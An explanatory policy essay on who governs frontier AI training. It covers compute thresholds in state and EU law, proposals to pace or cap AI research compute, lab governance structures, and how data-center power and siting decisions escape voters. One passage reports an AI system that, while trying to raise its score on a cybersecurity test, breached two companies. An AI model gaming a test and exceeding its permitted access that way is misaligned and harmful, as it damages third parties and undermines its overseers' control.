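| Compute threshold | 10²⁶ operations | 10²⁶ operations | 10²⁵ operations |
| Size test for the main duties | Revenue above $500 million | Revenue above $500 million | None |
| Main duties | Publish a safety framework; report serious incidents | Much the same, with incident reports within 72 hours | Test models, reduce serious risks, report incidents |
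| Who enforces it | Elected attorney general | Elected attorney general | European Commission |
| Largest fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Power to stop a training run | None | None | None, but it can restrict sale in the EU |

None of these laws makes a developer ask permission before training. New York's legislature had voted to forbid the release of a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the version that Hochul negotiated dropped that ban. Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has been able to demand documents, test a model itself, and have a company withdraw the model from the European market, but the company could still go on training it in Texas and selling it to Americans.

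The laws also differ in how easily officials can correct a bad threshold. The Commission can change the EU's threshold itself, unless the European Parliament or the member governments object. It can also apply the same rules to a model below 10²⁵ operations if the model is capable enough, and a developer above the threshold can argue that its model poses no serious risk. These exceptions are roughly the second test that Heim and Koessler had in mind. In California, a state department reviews the definitions each year from 2027 and makes recommendations, but the legislature has to pass a new law to change the threshold.

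### Most Claude models fall below 10²⁶

On December 4, 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that most of the Claude models released that year, including some that had advanced the frontier, were trained with fewer than 10²⁶ operations. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that outsiders generally overestimate the company's training compute, according to the Chinese news report *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (凤凰网, 2026). He attributed many of the recent gains to better algorithms rather than more compute.

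According to backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, the figure covers the later stages of training as well as the first. This matters because California's law counts those stages too. In a comment on the post, Vladimir Nesov noted that the word "most" does not rule out that Anthropic's largest models exceeded the threshold.

Under California's law, Anthropic needs only one model above 10²⁶ operations to count as a frontier developer, and it must then publish a safety framework. But it has to report on new releases and disclose incidents only for models that themselves exceed the threshold. A Claude model below the threshold can be among the most capable in the world and still be exempt from both duties. McCandlish said an incident involving Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models, had already escaped regulation because of the threshold.

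Some models do exceed the threshold. Our World in Data, using Epoch AI's estimates, ranks OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra highest, at about 9.4 × 10²⁶ operations. The top seven models are all from OpenAI, xAI, Meta and Google. About half of the notable models in the database have no figure, and many of those are the newest ones, so outsiders often can't tell whether a model exceeds the threshold. A law of this kind also gives the lightest duties to the company that trains most efficiently, although its models may be just as risky.

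Anthropic called a threshold of 10²⁶ operations a starting point when it supported California's bill, and since June 2026 it has recommended 10²⁵ for large developers. McCandlish expects the change to affect Anthropic more than most of its competitors. A lower threshold would close the present gap only temporarily. If better methods cut the compute needed for a given ability by two-thirds each year, a model that takes 10²⁶ operations today will take 10²⁵ in about two years.

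backslashN drew a gloomier conclusion about international agreements. Some proposals would let researchers publish better algorithms because inspectors would watch every cluster large enough to exploit them. If capable models need less compute than governments assumed, smaller clusters that nobody watches could soon be enough. That worry seems justified for companies and states that copy a known method. It is less of a problem for monitoring the leaders, whose heavy use of compute for experiments makes their total worth watching even if the size of one run has become a poor guide.

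An alternative is to set limits by measuring the model. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed in November that laboratories agree on limits based partly on pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text after its first stage of training. A lower loss means a more capable raw model, however much compute it took. Each laboratory would wait at a limit until it could understand and monitor its models well enough to go on. Kaplan welcomed the idea but saw drawbacks in basing limits on loss. Loss doesn't measure the effect of reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to write code and solve scientific problems, so a company could respect the limit and still make its models considerably more capable.

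### Who would a lower threshold burden?

David Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's science and technology council, has led the opposition to the proposed threshold of 10²⁵ operations. In October he attacked a draft bill in Congress that he said Anthropic had written. He said some of its ideas could be reasonable for true frontier companies but warned that it would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley", according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). He also said that leading models take about 10²⁷ operations, a hundred times the threshold, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026). He calls the plan regulatory capture, meaning that a large company is using regulation to hold back its rivals.

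He has a point about cost. Under the assumptions above, a run of 10²⁵ operations takes about 7 million chip-hours. At $2 an hour, that costs $14 million, not counting salaries and failed experiments. Many startups can afford that, but they would pay nearly as much as a large company for auditors and lawyers.

But his figure of 10²⁷ fits GPT-6 Astra much better than most Claude models, and a threshold set there would exclude nearly every model on the market. Lawmakers could also protect startups more directly by adding a company-size test, as California and New York did. With that test, the lower threshold would cover more of the big companies' models without covering more companies. Anthropic's own recommendation concerns large developers, so the dispute may be mainly about how the bill defines "large".

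*Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports that AI safety advocates see risks in small models too, especially those that anyone can download and strip of their safeguards. This is a reason to regulate small developers, but advocates who give it also concede Sacks's claim that the rules would reach well beyond the largest laboratories.

### Proposals to slow or block training

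In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools that could "deliberately pace" automated AI development, in which AI systems do much of the work of building their successors. The letter asked for a way to slow development but did not propose a particular limit. If the effort produced a treaty, two-thirds of the Senate would have to approve it. A president could also make a less formal agreement without a vote in Congress.

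In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) for companies to slow the improvement of their models. The leaders of several competitors supported him. *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that on September 29 they signed a voluntary accord at the White House that covers audits and board oversight. The White House was considering making it binding, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* (2026).

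*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 2026) outlined a federal law with five elements. Developers would have to assess the risks of their models, submit to testing and audits, and give outside evaluators access similar to an employee's. The fourth element would make a company wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to develop the next one. The fifth concerns the overall pace of frontier development, and Amodei suggested that the government have authority to block training runs or releases. He wrote that "the only way to ensure universal compliance is to mandate it in law".

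The power to block a training run would be new in the United States. Congress would have to create it and decide who could use it, on what evidence, and with what right of appeal. If it gave the job to an agency, as it gave electricity transmission to FERC, voters would have about as much say in a decision on a particular model as they have in a FERC order. A legislature could keep more control by writing the limits into the statute, but then it would have to amend them as quickly as the technology changed. California's 10²⁶ threshold, for example, became outdated within a year of taking effect.

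Critics disagree about what is wrong with the plan. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, thinks it is too weak. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (2026), he expects making superintelligent AI safe to take many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead over China. He wants the United States to pause AI research and development as soon as possible and then seek an agreement with Beijing. Amodei considers a pause neither feasible nor desirable, partly because authoritarian states might build the technology first.

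Others object to who is writing the rules. In *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), the political scientist Dave Karpf agrees with Amodei that competition makes the risks worse but does not trust the industry to restrain itself. Amodei compared outside evaluators to bank supervisors, and Karpf replies that supervisors influence banks only because the government can impose serious penalties.

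A recent evaluation supports Karpf. In October 2026, Anthropic gave METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, unusual access to study how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk, but *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to avoid helping other developers. That may be a good reason, but under a voluntary arrangement the company decides how much the public learns. A law could at least require the company to show a government agency the full evidence.

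Sacks's charge of regulatory capture fits the audits and risk assessments in Amodei's plan. It fits the waiting period and the blocking power less well, because they would fall mainly on the companies with the strongest models, including Anthropic. A company trying only to protect its lead would be unlikely to ask for those two measures, although it might count on Congress never passing them.

Congress has passed no new laws so far, and VandeHei and Allen counted none in the eleven weeks after Amodei's first essay. Democrats take control of both chambers in January 2027, and their leaders support a bill, but Trump has dismissed calls for regulation (Stanton, 2026, *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*). Overriding a veto would take two-thirds of each chamber, so a bill would need either his consent or many Republican votes.

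### Capping the share of compute for research

A newer group of proposals would limit how much of a company's compute goes into making better models, without limiting its total compute. Romeo Dean and Thomas Larsen published a detailed version, *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (2026), in November. In their example, a company cuts the share of compute it devotes to improving capabilities from 66% to 20% and gives 51% to serving customers. The company would log each job's purpose and chip-hours and publish the totals. Dean and Larsen concede that a company determined to cheat could get around basic logs, but they think stronger auditing could keep the error to about 6%.

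Much depends on what counts as improving capabilities. Westover and Sheffield (2026) point out in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?* that the simplest rule would be to count everything an AI company does. They prefer a narrower definition that lets companies use compute for safety research and for serving outside customers. In doubtful cases, they would rather count harmless work as capabilities research than miss real capabilities research.

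A share is also a weaker limit than it looks when the total is growing. During 2025, OpenAI's capacity grew to about 3.2 times its earlier size. A company that cut its research share from 66% to 20% and then grew at that rate would, after a year, be using:

20% × 3.2 = 64% of its original total.

Its research would have almost as much compute as before the cut. The cap would have set it back by about a year, unless regulators kept lowering the percentage.

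California may be the first state to try to regulate computing power itself. On December 8, 2026, State Senator Josh Becker introduced Senate Bill 27, the Keeping Human Control of AI Act. Starting in April 2027, it would cap the percentage of compute that the largest developers use for frontier research. It would also make them wait before using a new model for that research. The cap would apply to developers that had spent more than $1 billion on frontier research in the previous year and trained a model using more than 10²⁵ operations. The bill leaves both the percentage and the length of the wait blank.

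Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, who have advised one of the bill's sponsors, strongly support it in *Analyzing SB 27* (2026) but list serious weaknesses. The bill would exempt models below 10²⁵ operations, so a company might do its research with small models that outperform the large ones of a few months earlier. Each developer could choose its own method of counting operations. Independent checks of the compute figures would begin only in October 2028, eighteen months after the cap. A frontier company might also let a startup do the research and then benefit from the results. Lifland and colleagues hope the bill would gain about a year, which they call quite optimistic.

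The cap would apply to the developer rather than to a building, so a company could not avoid it just by moving a data center to another state. This is a large advantage over zoning and state permits. The companies would probably challenge the law in court as a burden on interstate commerce, and in December 2025 Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to sue states over their AI laws.

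The bill would also give elected officials more control than any American law now does. The legislature would create the cap, and the elected attorney general would enforce it, with fines of up to $1 million or a share of worldwide revenue for each day of a violation. From July 2027, the state's Office of Emergency Services, whose director the governor appoints, could limit the pace of AI progress in other ways. If the legislature rejected the bill, Californians could try to pass a similar cap themselves. The state constitution lets citizens put a statute on the ballot by gathering signatures equal to 5% of the votes cast in the last election for governor.

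## What do the companies decide on their own?

Frontier AI companies will keep making the largest decisions about compute themselves unless a bill like California's becomes law. No agency approves their budgets for chips and data centers or chooses the states they build in. The companies also decide how to divide their compute among training, experiments and customers, and when to start a training run. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent about $7 billion on compute in 2024, roughly $5 billion of it on research and training, and no regulator had a say in that split.

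### Who can say no inside the company?

At Meta, Google and SpaceX, the founders can outvote all the other shareholders because their shares carry extra votes. An investor who thinks Meta is spending too much on data centers can sell the stock but cannot make Mark Zuckerberg spend less. OpenAI and Anthropic have each given another body some power over the board.

| Company | Who elects the board | Special check | Main limit of the check |
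|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | Mark Zuckerberg, with around 60% of the votes | None comparable | |
| Google | Larry Page and Sergey Brin, with just over half of the votes at its parent, Alphabet | None comparable | |
| SpaceXAI | Elon Musk, who had about 79% of SpaceX's votes before it took over xAI | None comparable | |
| OpenAI | The nonprofit OpenAI Foundation | The foundation's safety committee can halt a model's release | Doesn't cover spending on compute |
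| Anthropic | A trust elects the majority; the co-founders control the vote on the rest | The trustees have no financial stake | Founders and employees together can overrule the trust |

OpenAI and Anthropic are also public benefit corporations, whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose against shareholders' profits. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed before it sold shares to the public, gives its purpose as developing advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. This status protects directors who turn down a profit more than it restrains those who pursue one. Under Delaware law, only shareholders with at least 2% of the shares, or $2 million of stock at a listed company if that is less, can sue over how directors balance the two, so the neighbors of a data center cannot. A company can also give up the status, as xAI did in 2024.

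Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust has five seats. In October 2026, four were filled, by the head of a health charity, the head of a national-security think tank, the former Federal Reserve chairman Ben Bernanke and a Harvard physicist. Because the trustees elect most of the board, they could in principle replace directors who approved a reckless training run. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) also describes a right to advance notice of some major decisions, but this right does not let the trustees block them. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz thinks the trust looks like a good governance body rather than an AI safety body (Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*). That seems fair, because these trustees can judge whether managers are honest and careful but would need other people to tell them whether a model is dangerous.

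The trust shares control with Anthropic's seven co-founders. They jointly hold one special share with 50.1% of the vote on nearly everything else that shareholders decide, and new stock cannot dilute it. If most of the founders can't agree, the share's votes are split in the same proportions as the public's (Lichtenberg 2026, *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*). The share disappears after 90 days with fewer than three founders remaining. The trust is therefore a better check on one wayward executive than on a united founding team.

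OpenAI's foundation can appoint and remove every director of the company. In October 2025 the attorneys general of California and Delaware let OpenAI restructure on several conditions, including the safety committee's power over releases. Voters elect both officials, so this agreement is probably the closest thing to a public check inside a frontier AI company. But the foundation and the company began with nearly the same directors. The terms could also change. OpenAI filed confidentially for a share sale in June 2026 but had not decided on a date (Wehner, 2026, *OpenAI signals potential stock market debut while weighing private-company advantages*). A critic quoted by Fortune (2026) would not be surprised if the company asked the attorneys general to modify the agreement to help the sale.

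### Suppliers and lenders

Anthropic and OpenAI rent most of their compute, so cloud companies can limit how fast the two companies grow. Amazon and Google own non-voting shares in Anthropic, so their influence comes from their contracts and data centers. Google also supplies chips to Anthropic and competes with it. When chips are scarce, Nvidia and other chipmakers decide which customers get them first.

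Long contracts also tie the AI companies' own hands. Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's compute commitments at roughly $800 billion, against $131 billion of cash:

$800 billion ÷ $131 billion ≈ 6.

Most of that money has to come from future sales or new investors. Anthropic could afford a short slowdown, but a long one would threaten the revenue it needs to pay its suppliers. Its managers gave up some of their freedom to slow down when they signed the contracts.

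Lenders and investors can turn down a project without explaining why to the public. In December 2025 the investment firm Blue Owl, which had backed other Oracle data centers, did not invest in the one in Saline Township. The developer found other funding and went ahead. A lender mainly cares whether the tenant will pay rent long enough to cover the debt. It has little reason to ask about household electricity bills or the safety of a model unless they threaten repayment.

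### Gas turbines on trailers

A company that generates its own electricity largely avoids the utility commission, but it still needs a gas supply and usually an air permit. If it keeps a grid connection, it may also fall under FERC's rules on loads beside power plants. xAI has tested how few approvals a company can operate with.

xAI opened its first Memphis data center in 2024, before the TVA had approved the 150 MW it wanted, and filled the gap with gas turbines on trailers. The Shelby County Health Department, which issues air permits in Memphis, treated them as temporary equipment that needed no permit in its first year. In spring 2025 environmental lawyers counted 35 turbines in aerial photographs. That July the department issued a permit for 15. By then xAI had already trained and released a new model at the site.

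For its second Memphis data center, Colossus 2, xAI put the turbines just across the state line in Southaven, Mississippi, so Mississippi's environmental regulator decided whether they needed an air permit. In July 2025 the regulator told xAI that they didn't. It considered the turbines mobile because each sat on a trailer, and temporary because each would stay for less than 12 months.

The NAACP, a civil rights organization, sued xAI in April 2026. It alleges that xAI and a subsidiary installed gas turbines without permits between August and December 2025, and that at least 27 were there by April (Stan 2026, *xAI loses bid to dismiss NAACP lawsuit over Mississippi gas turbines*). Together they can generate at least 495 MW, about two-fifths of the peak demand that Epoch AI's figures imply for Colossus 2 in November.

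The Justice Department sided with xAI. It asked to join the case and have it dismissed, arguing that the NAACP could not sue if the government objected (Law360's *DOJ Wants NAACP's Air Permit Suit Against XAI Tossed*). The court refused on October 19. On October 30, Judge Debra Brown also rejected xAI's request to dismiss the case. She held that Mississippi's opinion did not bind the court and that the plant was not a mobile source under the federal rules the state had adopted. Her ruling lets the lawsuit continue but doesn't order xAI to switch off the turbines.

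The NAACP wants pollution controls and penalties of up to $124,426 a day for each violation. One violation lasting a year would cost at most:

$124,426 × 365 ≈ $45 million.

At Epoch AI's typical cost of $44 billion per gigawatt, Colossus 2 would have cost about $42 billion, so this penalty would add about 0.1%. If the court counted each of the 27 turbines as a separate violation, the maximum would be about $1.2 billion a year, a large sum even for xAI. But any penalty will come long after the turbines began powering the data center, and waiting a year for a grid connection might have cost the company more.

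*Judge throws out U.S. DOJ attempt to deny communities' day in court* (2026), a statement from Earthjustice, which represents the NAACP, says such lawsuits are often a last resort for communities when regulators fail to act. Memphis residents had few alternatives because they live next to Southaven but have no vote in Mississippi.

### Choosing among states

Companies can train a model almost anywhere with enough power, because users reach the finished model over the internet. Most therefore have more than two states to choose from, and can compare them on speed, electricity prices and taxes while negotiating with several at once. In January 2026 Mississippi's governor, Tate Reeves, announced that xAI would spend more than $20 billion on a data center in Southaven. A state program exempts such projects from sales tax on computing equipment and from corporate income and franchise taxes.

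West Virginia has made a more unusual offer, a 2025 law that lets certain large data centers and the power plants that serve them bypass local zoning altogether. This gives the state an advantage in attracting companies that fear local opposition. President Trump argued for such offers in July 2026, when he told governors and executives that if they refused the money, "somebody else is going to take it".

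A company's threat to leave is not always credible. Sites with spare transmission lines, gas pipelines and quick permits are scarce, and a developer that has already ordered chips can't easily start again elsewhere. After AEP Ohio adopted its strict tariff, 13 GW of data-center requests remained. States with good sites can probably demand more than many do, especially on collateral and minimum bills, which cost little to a company that intends to build and pay.

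### The Ratepayer Protection Pledge

On March 4, 2026, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI signed the Ratepayer Protection Pledge, which White House's *President Trump Secures Historic Commitment to Keep Electricity Costs Down* (2026) presents as a promise that new data centers won't raise household electricity prices. Anthropic was not among the seven, but it had made a similar promise of its own in February. TechInformed and the American Public Power Association list the main terms. The companies will:

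- build, bring or buy "new or otherwise additive" power supply to cover their needs;
- pay for the power lines and other upgrades their data centers require;
- negotiate separate rates with utilities and states, and pay them whether or not they use the electricity;
- work with grid operators to make backup generators available in emergencies.

The pledge is voluntary, and no agency enforces it. It gives a household no claim against the companies if its bill rises. The promises become binding only if a utility writes them into a tariff or contract, which a commission can then enforce. Many of those contracts are confidential, so outsiders would struggle to check whether a company has kept its word.

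On July 23 the White House expanded the pledge to governors and electricity companies. It said 23 governors and at least 187 companies had signed, including 55 utilities and 27 data center developers. The pledge was still nonbinding, and it was unclear whether it would save customers any money, according to Boak and Daly (2026) in *Trump expands a voluntary pledge to protect consumers from high utility bills*.

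There is little evidence so far that the companies are complying with the pledge. Neither they nor the White House appear to have published a comparison of each company's new demand with the new supply it has paid for. Some of the contracts that most resemble the pledge, such as those for the Saline site, predate it.

PJM's July 2026 capacity auction still fell short of its target. New power plants take years to build, so the shortfall doesn't prove that anyone broke a promise. But if a data center opens in 2027 and its promised power plant opens in 2030, households compete with the data center for electricity in the meantime, even if the company eventually keeps its pledge.

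The phrase "or otherwise additive" is also vague enough to dispute. A company might count a plant that someone else would have built anyway, or one too far away to relieve the local grid. The terms cover bills and reliability, not pollution. xAI could say it is keeping its promise to bring its own power by running its Southaven turbines, while the NAACP argues in court that they violate the Clean Air Act.

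### Anthropic's six-week delay

On November 30, 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. No law required the delay, and he said no safety or security incident had prompted it. He wanted more time to secure the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief could copy) and to improve its alignment, meaning how reliably it does what its developers intend. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the company also moved more than 100 technical employees to areas such as alignment.

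Amodei considers a six-week delay very substantial in an industry where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The AI Futures Project estimates that the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though Lifland thinks the model slightly underestimates the effect. Both can be right, because research continues while the training run waits, so the run can start with better methods and make up much of the lost time. The company can also use the chips for experiments or customers in the meantime.

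The forecast measures only timing. If Anthropic used the six weeks to make the model much harder to steal, the delay could be worth far more than three days.

A second measure would probably slow progress more. Anthropic is trying out a 14-day wait before it uses each new frontier model to help improve the next one. Lifland's group estimates that keeping this up throughout the period of rapid progress would delay full automation of AI research by about two weeks and automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks.

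*AI: Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’* (Parekh, 2026) reports that Anthropic's shares were up about 8% in early trading on the announcement, after dipping below their initial price of $83 the week before. One morning's trading is weak evidence, but it gives no sign that investors punish a short delay. They might react differently to a year's delay.

Anthropic can reverse all of this at any time. Mowshowitz read its October share filing as saying that it would not slow down unless the whole industry did, but a month later it took a more cautious position and announced a delay of its own. Its next change might be away from caution, because he also read the filing as making AI that improves AI the core of the business plan and warning that Anthropic would lose to rivals without it.

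OpenAI also paused training after an AI system trying to raise its score on a cybersecurity test breached two companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the breach forced the company to stop for a time, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who now works on AI standards, told Fortune (2026) that temporary slowdowns were a good first step, but that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing" instead of ad hoc decisions.

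### Should the companies have these decisions?

The companies' best argument for deciding on their own is that they can act faster than governments. Anthropic moved a training run by six weeks without a hearing, a vote or a lawsuit, while New York's study of data centers will take about a year. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compares political institutions to Treebeard, a very slow tree creature in *The Lord of the Rings*. But a company can speed up as easily as it can slow down, and governments are not always slow. *‘All Together Now’ in AI* (Parekh, 2026) reports that the US government took Anthropic's best models off the market for twenty days in June 2026 and then restricted OpenAI's. Those actions interrupted sales of finished models but left the companies in control of training and compute.

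Companies also know their own models better than any agency does. This is a good reason to involve them in writing technical rules, but a weaker reason to leave the decisions to them, because they know more partly by keeping information to themselves, as METR found when Anthropic removed evidence from its assessment.

At most of these companies, ordinary investors don't decide how their money is spent, although another argument is that they should because they are risking it. Anthropic's share filing says that buyers of its public stock "generally will not be able to affect the outcome" of a shareholder vote. Investors also wouldn't bear all the losses. The same filing warns of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", and if a data center closes early, other electricity customers can be left paying for its power plant.

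The companies can also point to competition with China, as opponents of a national moratorium do. That is a reasonable objection to a rule that binds only American companies. But competition also makes voluntary restraint unreliable. *Pacing the Frontier*, which 1,386 employees of AI companies had signed by late 2026, describes "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow". Axios calls this a prisoner's dilemma. The companies might all prefer a slower race, but any company that slows down alone falls behind. A federal law could solve this problem among American companies, though not between countries.

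Amodei thinks competition can also improve behavior, in what he calls a "Race to the Top". Anthropic asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which Anthropic practices attracted them. He says those companies then almost always become more interested in the practice. This could well work for measures that require little sacrifice, such as publishing safety research. It is much less likely to persuade a rival to give up months of progress, and Amodei wants a law for that.

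Altman argued in June that AI should be widely distributed rather than controlled by a handful of companies or governments (Business Today's *OpenAI files for IPO, says AI should not concentrate power* (2026)). But access doesn't by itself give people control, since a person can use ChatGPT every day without having any say in where OpenAI builds or what it trains.

Lifland expects government control to bring bitter disputes over which models are too dangerous to train or release, and he sees "many huge problems" with letting officials decide. He would still rather give officials the power to block a model than trust the companies to weigh the risks and benefits of their own work.

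## Why do voters have so little direct say?

Companies cannot make some decisions alone. OpenAI had to go through Georgia's utility regulator to get electricity for the $20 billion data center it plans in Effingham County, near Savannah. The power contract took effect in August 2026 without a vote by any elected official, even though Georgia is one of the few states where voters elect the utility regulator. The contract's terms are secret. The site could draw 3,200 MW, more than twice as much as the one in Saline Township.

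### Who approved the contract?

Voters rarely decide on a power contract because they hand the job to someone who then hands it on. Georgia's chain is one link shorter than Michigan's on paper, but it ended further from the voters:

| | Saline Township, Michigan | Effingham County, Georgia |
|---|---|---|
| Voters elect | The governor | Five utility commissioners, statewide |
| Who chooses the commissioners | The governor, for six years | The voters, normally for six years |
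| Who examined the contract | Commission staff | Commission staff |
| Who approved it | Three commissioners, by vote | Nobody voted; it took effect because staff did not object |

Georgia's commission set up this process itself in 2025 for customers of 100 MW or more. Georgia Power, the state's largest utility, sends each contract to the commission's staff. The contract goes ahead unless the staff object within 30 days and the commissioners then act within another 30, according to The Current GA (2026), a coastal news site.

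Georgia Power filed the OpenAI contract on July 15, a week before the public learned of the project. According to the Atlanta newspaper AJC (2026), in mid-August the staff were ready to object, which they had never done under these rules. Georgia Power extended the deadline to August 26, the day before the commissioners' next committee meeting. The staff won some concessions and dropped their objection. In a letter the next day, Georgia Power (2026) described the contract as "deemed approved".

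Peter Hubbard, one of the commissioners, pointed out that this single contract was far larger than what the commission usually approves in its 20-year plans, which go through a contested case. The process is still defensible because the staff include engineers and financial analysts, they had reviewed six earlier contracts, and commissioners of both parties supported the result. A vote might well have ended the same way, but it would have recorded each commissioner's position, which voters could have used at the next election.

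Elections also don't always take place. A lawsuit over the representation of Black voters halted Georgia's 2022 commission elections, and Georgians did not vote for a commissioner again until 2025. S&P Global reported that two incumbents had been due to face challengers in 2022.

### Does electing commissioners change anything?

Ten states elect their utility commissioners, and nine of them had seats on the ballot in 2026 (Krawczyk, *Voters in 9 states will pick the people overseeing their power bills*, 2026). In the other 40, governors or legislatures choose the commissioners. The legislature chooses them in Virginia, the largest data-center market (SEEA's survey of the Southeast, *Power & Policy*, 2026).

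Research on whether electing regulators matters is mixed. Early statistical comparisons found no reliable difference in electricity prices. *Elected Versus Appointed Regulators* (2003), by the economists Timothy Besley and Stephen Coate, followed states over several decades and found lower household prices where voters elect the commission. *Do elections prevent regulatory capture*, a University of Missouri paper on electricity and gas prices and gas rate cases, also found some evidence that elections lead to decisions that favor consumers.

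All these studies are limited because few states elect commissioners, states seldom change systems, and those that elect differ from the others in fuel, weather and the age of their power plants. Raw comparisons of bills are even less useful. States Newsroom's *Ending Alabama PSC elections will likely do little to lower power bills* (2026) gives average monthly bills of almost $200 in Hawaii and Maryland, which appoint commissioners, and $183 in Alabama and $109 in Montana, which elect them. Ari Peskoe, who co-wrote the Harvard review of special contracts, told the outlet that bills reflect decades of investment decisions. None of the studies examined data-center contracts, so they are weak evidence about those contracts in either direction.

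Alabama elects its utility commissioners, so it is a good test of how much influence elections alone give voters. Under a formula in use since 1982, Alabama Power does not have to defend its prices in a public rate hearing. Daniel Tait, who runs the consumer and clean-energy group Energy Alabama, thinks that opening up this process would lower bills more than changing how commissioners are chosen. A 2026 bill, the Alabama Legislature's *SB268*, noted that every sitting commissioner had first joined the commission through an appointment by the governor.

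A new state law will further weaken Alabama's elected commissioners by shifting much of their power to an appointed energy secretary. According to Inside Climate News' *Alabama Governor Names Four New PSC Members*, the commission will grow from three members to seven in January 2027, and the governor's appointees will hold the four new seats until voters can fill them. The secretary will set the commission's agenda, and overruling the secretary will take five of the seven votes.

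Some people think regulators should be appointed. According to SB268, Alabama elects none of its other regulators, including those for banking and insurance. Many voters also know little about the job. *How Georgia supercharged sleepy utility board elections* (Skibell, 2026) describes a Georgia voter who had never heard of the commission until organizers came to her apartment complex. This is a weakness of elections, but voters who have never heard of an elected commission are unlikely to watch an appointed one more closely.

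### Taking part in a case

Anyone can usually speak at a commission's public hearing, but only parties can take full part in a contested case. To become a party, a group asks to intervene and generally has to show that the decision affects it in a particular way and that nobody else in the case already represents its interest. A commission can turn away a resident whose only stake is a slightly higher bill. Energy Alabama and an environmental law group had to ask the state's supreme court to let them join the case that sets Alabama Power's fuel charge.

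An intervenor also needs a lawyer and usually an expert witness. Suppose the two work 400 hours between them at $300 an hour:

400 × $300 = $120,000.

If they win the 80% minimum bill from the earlier example of a half-used data center, each household pays $48 a year instead of $120. A million households together save $72 million, but no single household would spend $120,000 to save $72. The utility doesn't face this problem, because commissions usually let it recover reasonable legal costs from its customers. California and a few other states reduce this advantage by repaying the costs of groups that contribute substantially to a decision.

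Filing a public comment costs almost nothing, but comments don't bind the commission. Commissioners must base a decision on the evidence in the record, and a comment is normally not sworn testimony that the other side can question. A court could overturn a decision based only on the number of objections. In December 2025, Georgia's commissioners faced emotional public opposition at a meeting of nearly three and a half hours. Protesters chanted "nay" as the commissioners voted 5–0 to let Georgia Power add 9,885 MW of supply, according to FOX 5 Atlanta's *PSC approves Georgia Power expansion amid protest*. More than 5,500 comments did not stop the Saline contracts either.

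There is a good reason public comments aren't binding. If they were, the best-organized group would win, and that could easily be a company with thousands of employees. But comments can still change what officials ask for. A Sierra Club organizer credited public outcry with the first steps toward openness on the OpenAI contract.

Most states also have a consumer advocate, a public office that intervenes on behalf of utility customers and can usually read confidential documents. This solves much of the cost problem. Consumer advocates helped win AEP Ohio's tariff, and Michigan's attorney general is still fighting the Saline approval. But an advocate has no vote on the commission and must represent all households, including those that welcome a data center. If the commission approves a contract without a contested case, the advocate may have no hearing to take part in.

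Georgia's legislature stopped funding its consumer advocate in 2008, which left much of that role to the commission's own public-interest staff. In early 2026 several groups asked the commission to reconsider the December vote. The commissioners refused, as the staff had urged (AJC, 2026).

### Nondisclosure agreements and shell companies

OpenAI insisted that Effingham County officials sign nondisclosure agreements while it compared possible sites. *OpenAI in Georgia* (Van Brimmer, 2026) reports that Brandt Herndon, who heads the county's industrial development authority, estimated that 75% of his projects involve such an agreement. Companies have ordinary business reasons for these agreements. Landowners raise their prices when they hear that a rich buyer is looking, and a company gets better offers if competing counties can't share information.

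The secrecy mattered in Effingham because most of the important decisions had already been made by the time of the announcement, which left residents little say afterward. In late 2024, about a year before OpenAI first made contact, the county updated its zoning to allow data centers "by right", meaning without significant review. Hardly anyone noticed the change in the ten-page table of uses. When OpenAI announced its plans on July 22, 2026, the project needed no rezoning, so there was no rezoning vote for residents to oppose.

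Residents argue that the agreements covered only OpenAI's project and that officials could have held a public discussion about data centers in general. The county manager, Tim Callanan, replied that the industrial zoning was already strict enough to protect the community. The Effingham Herald's *Effingham Approves OpenAI Site Plan, Tables Moratorium* (2026) reports that the county's elected commissioners unanimously approved the site plan in November and put off a proposed moratorium until January.

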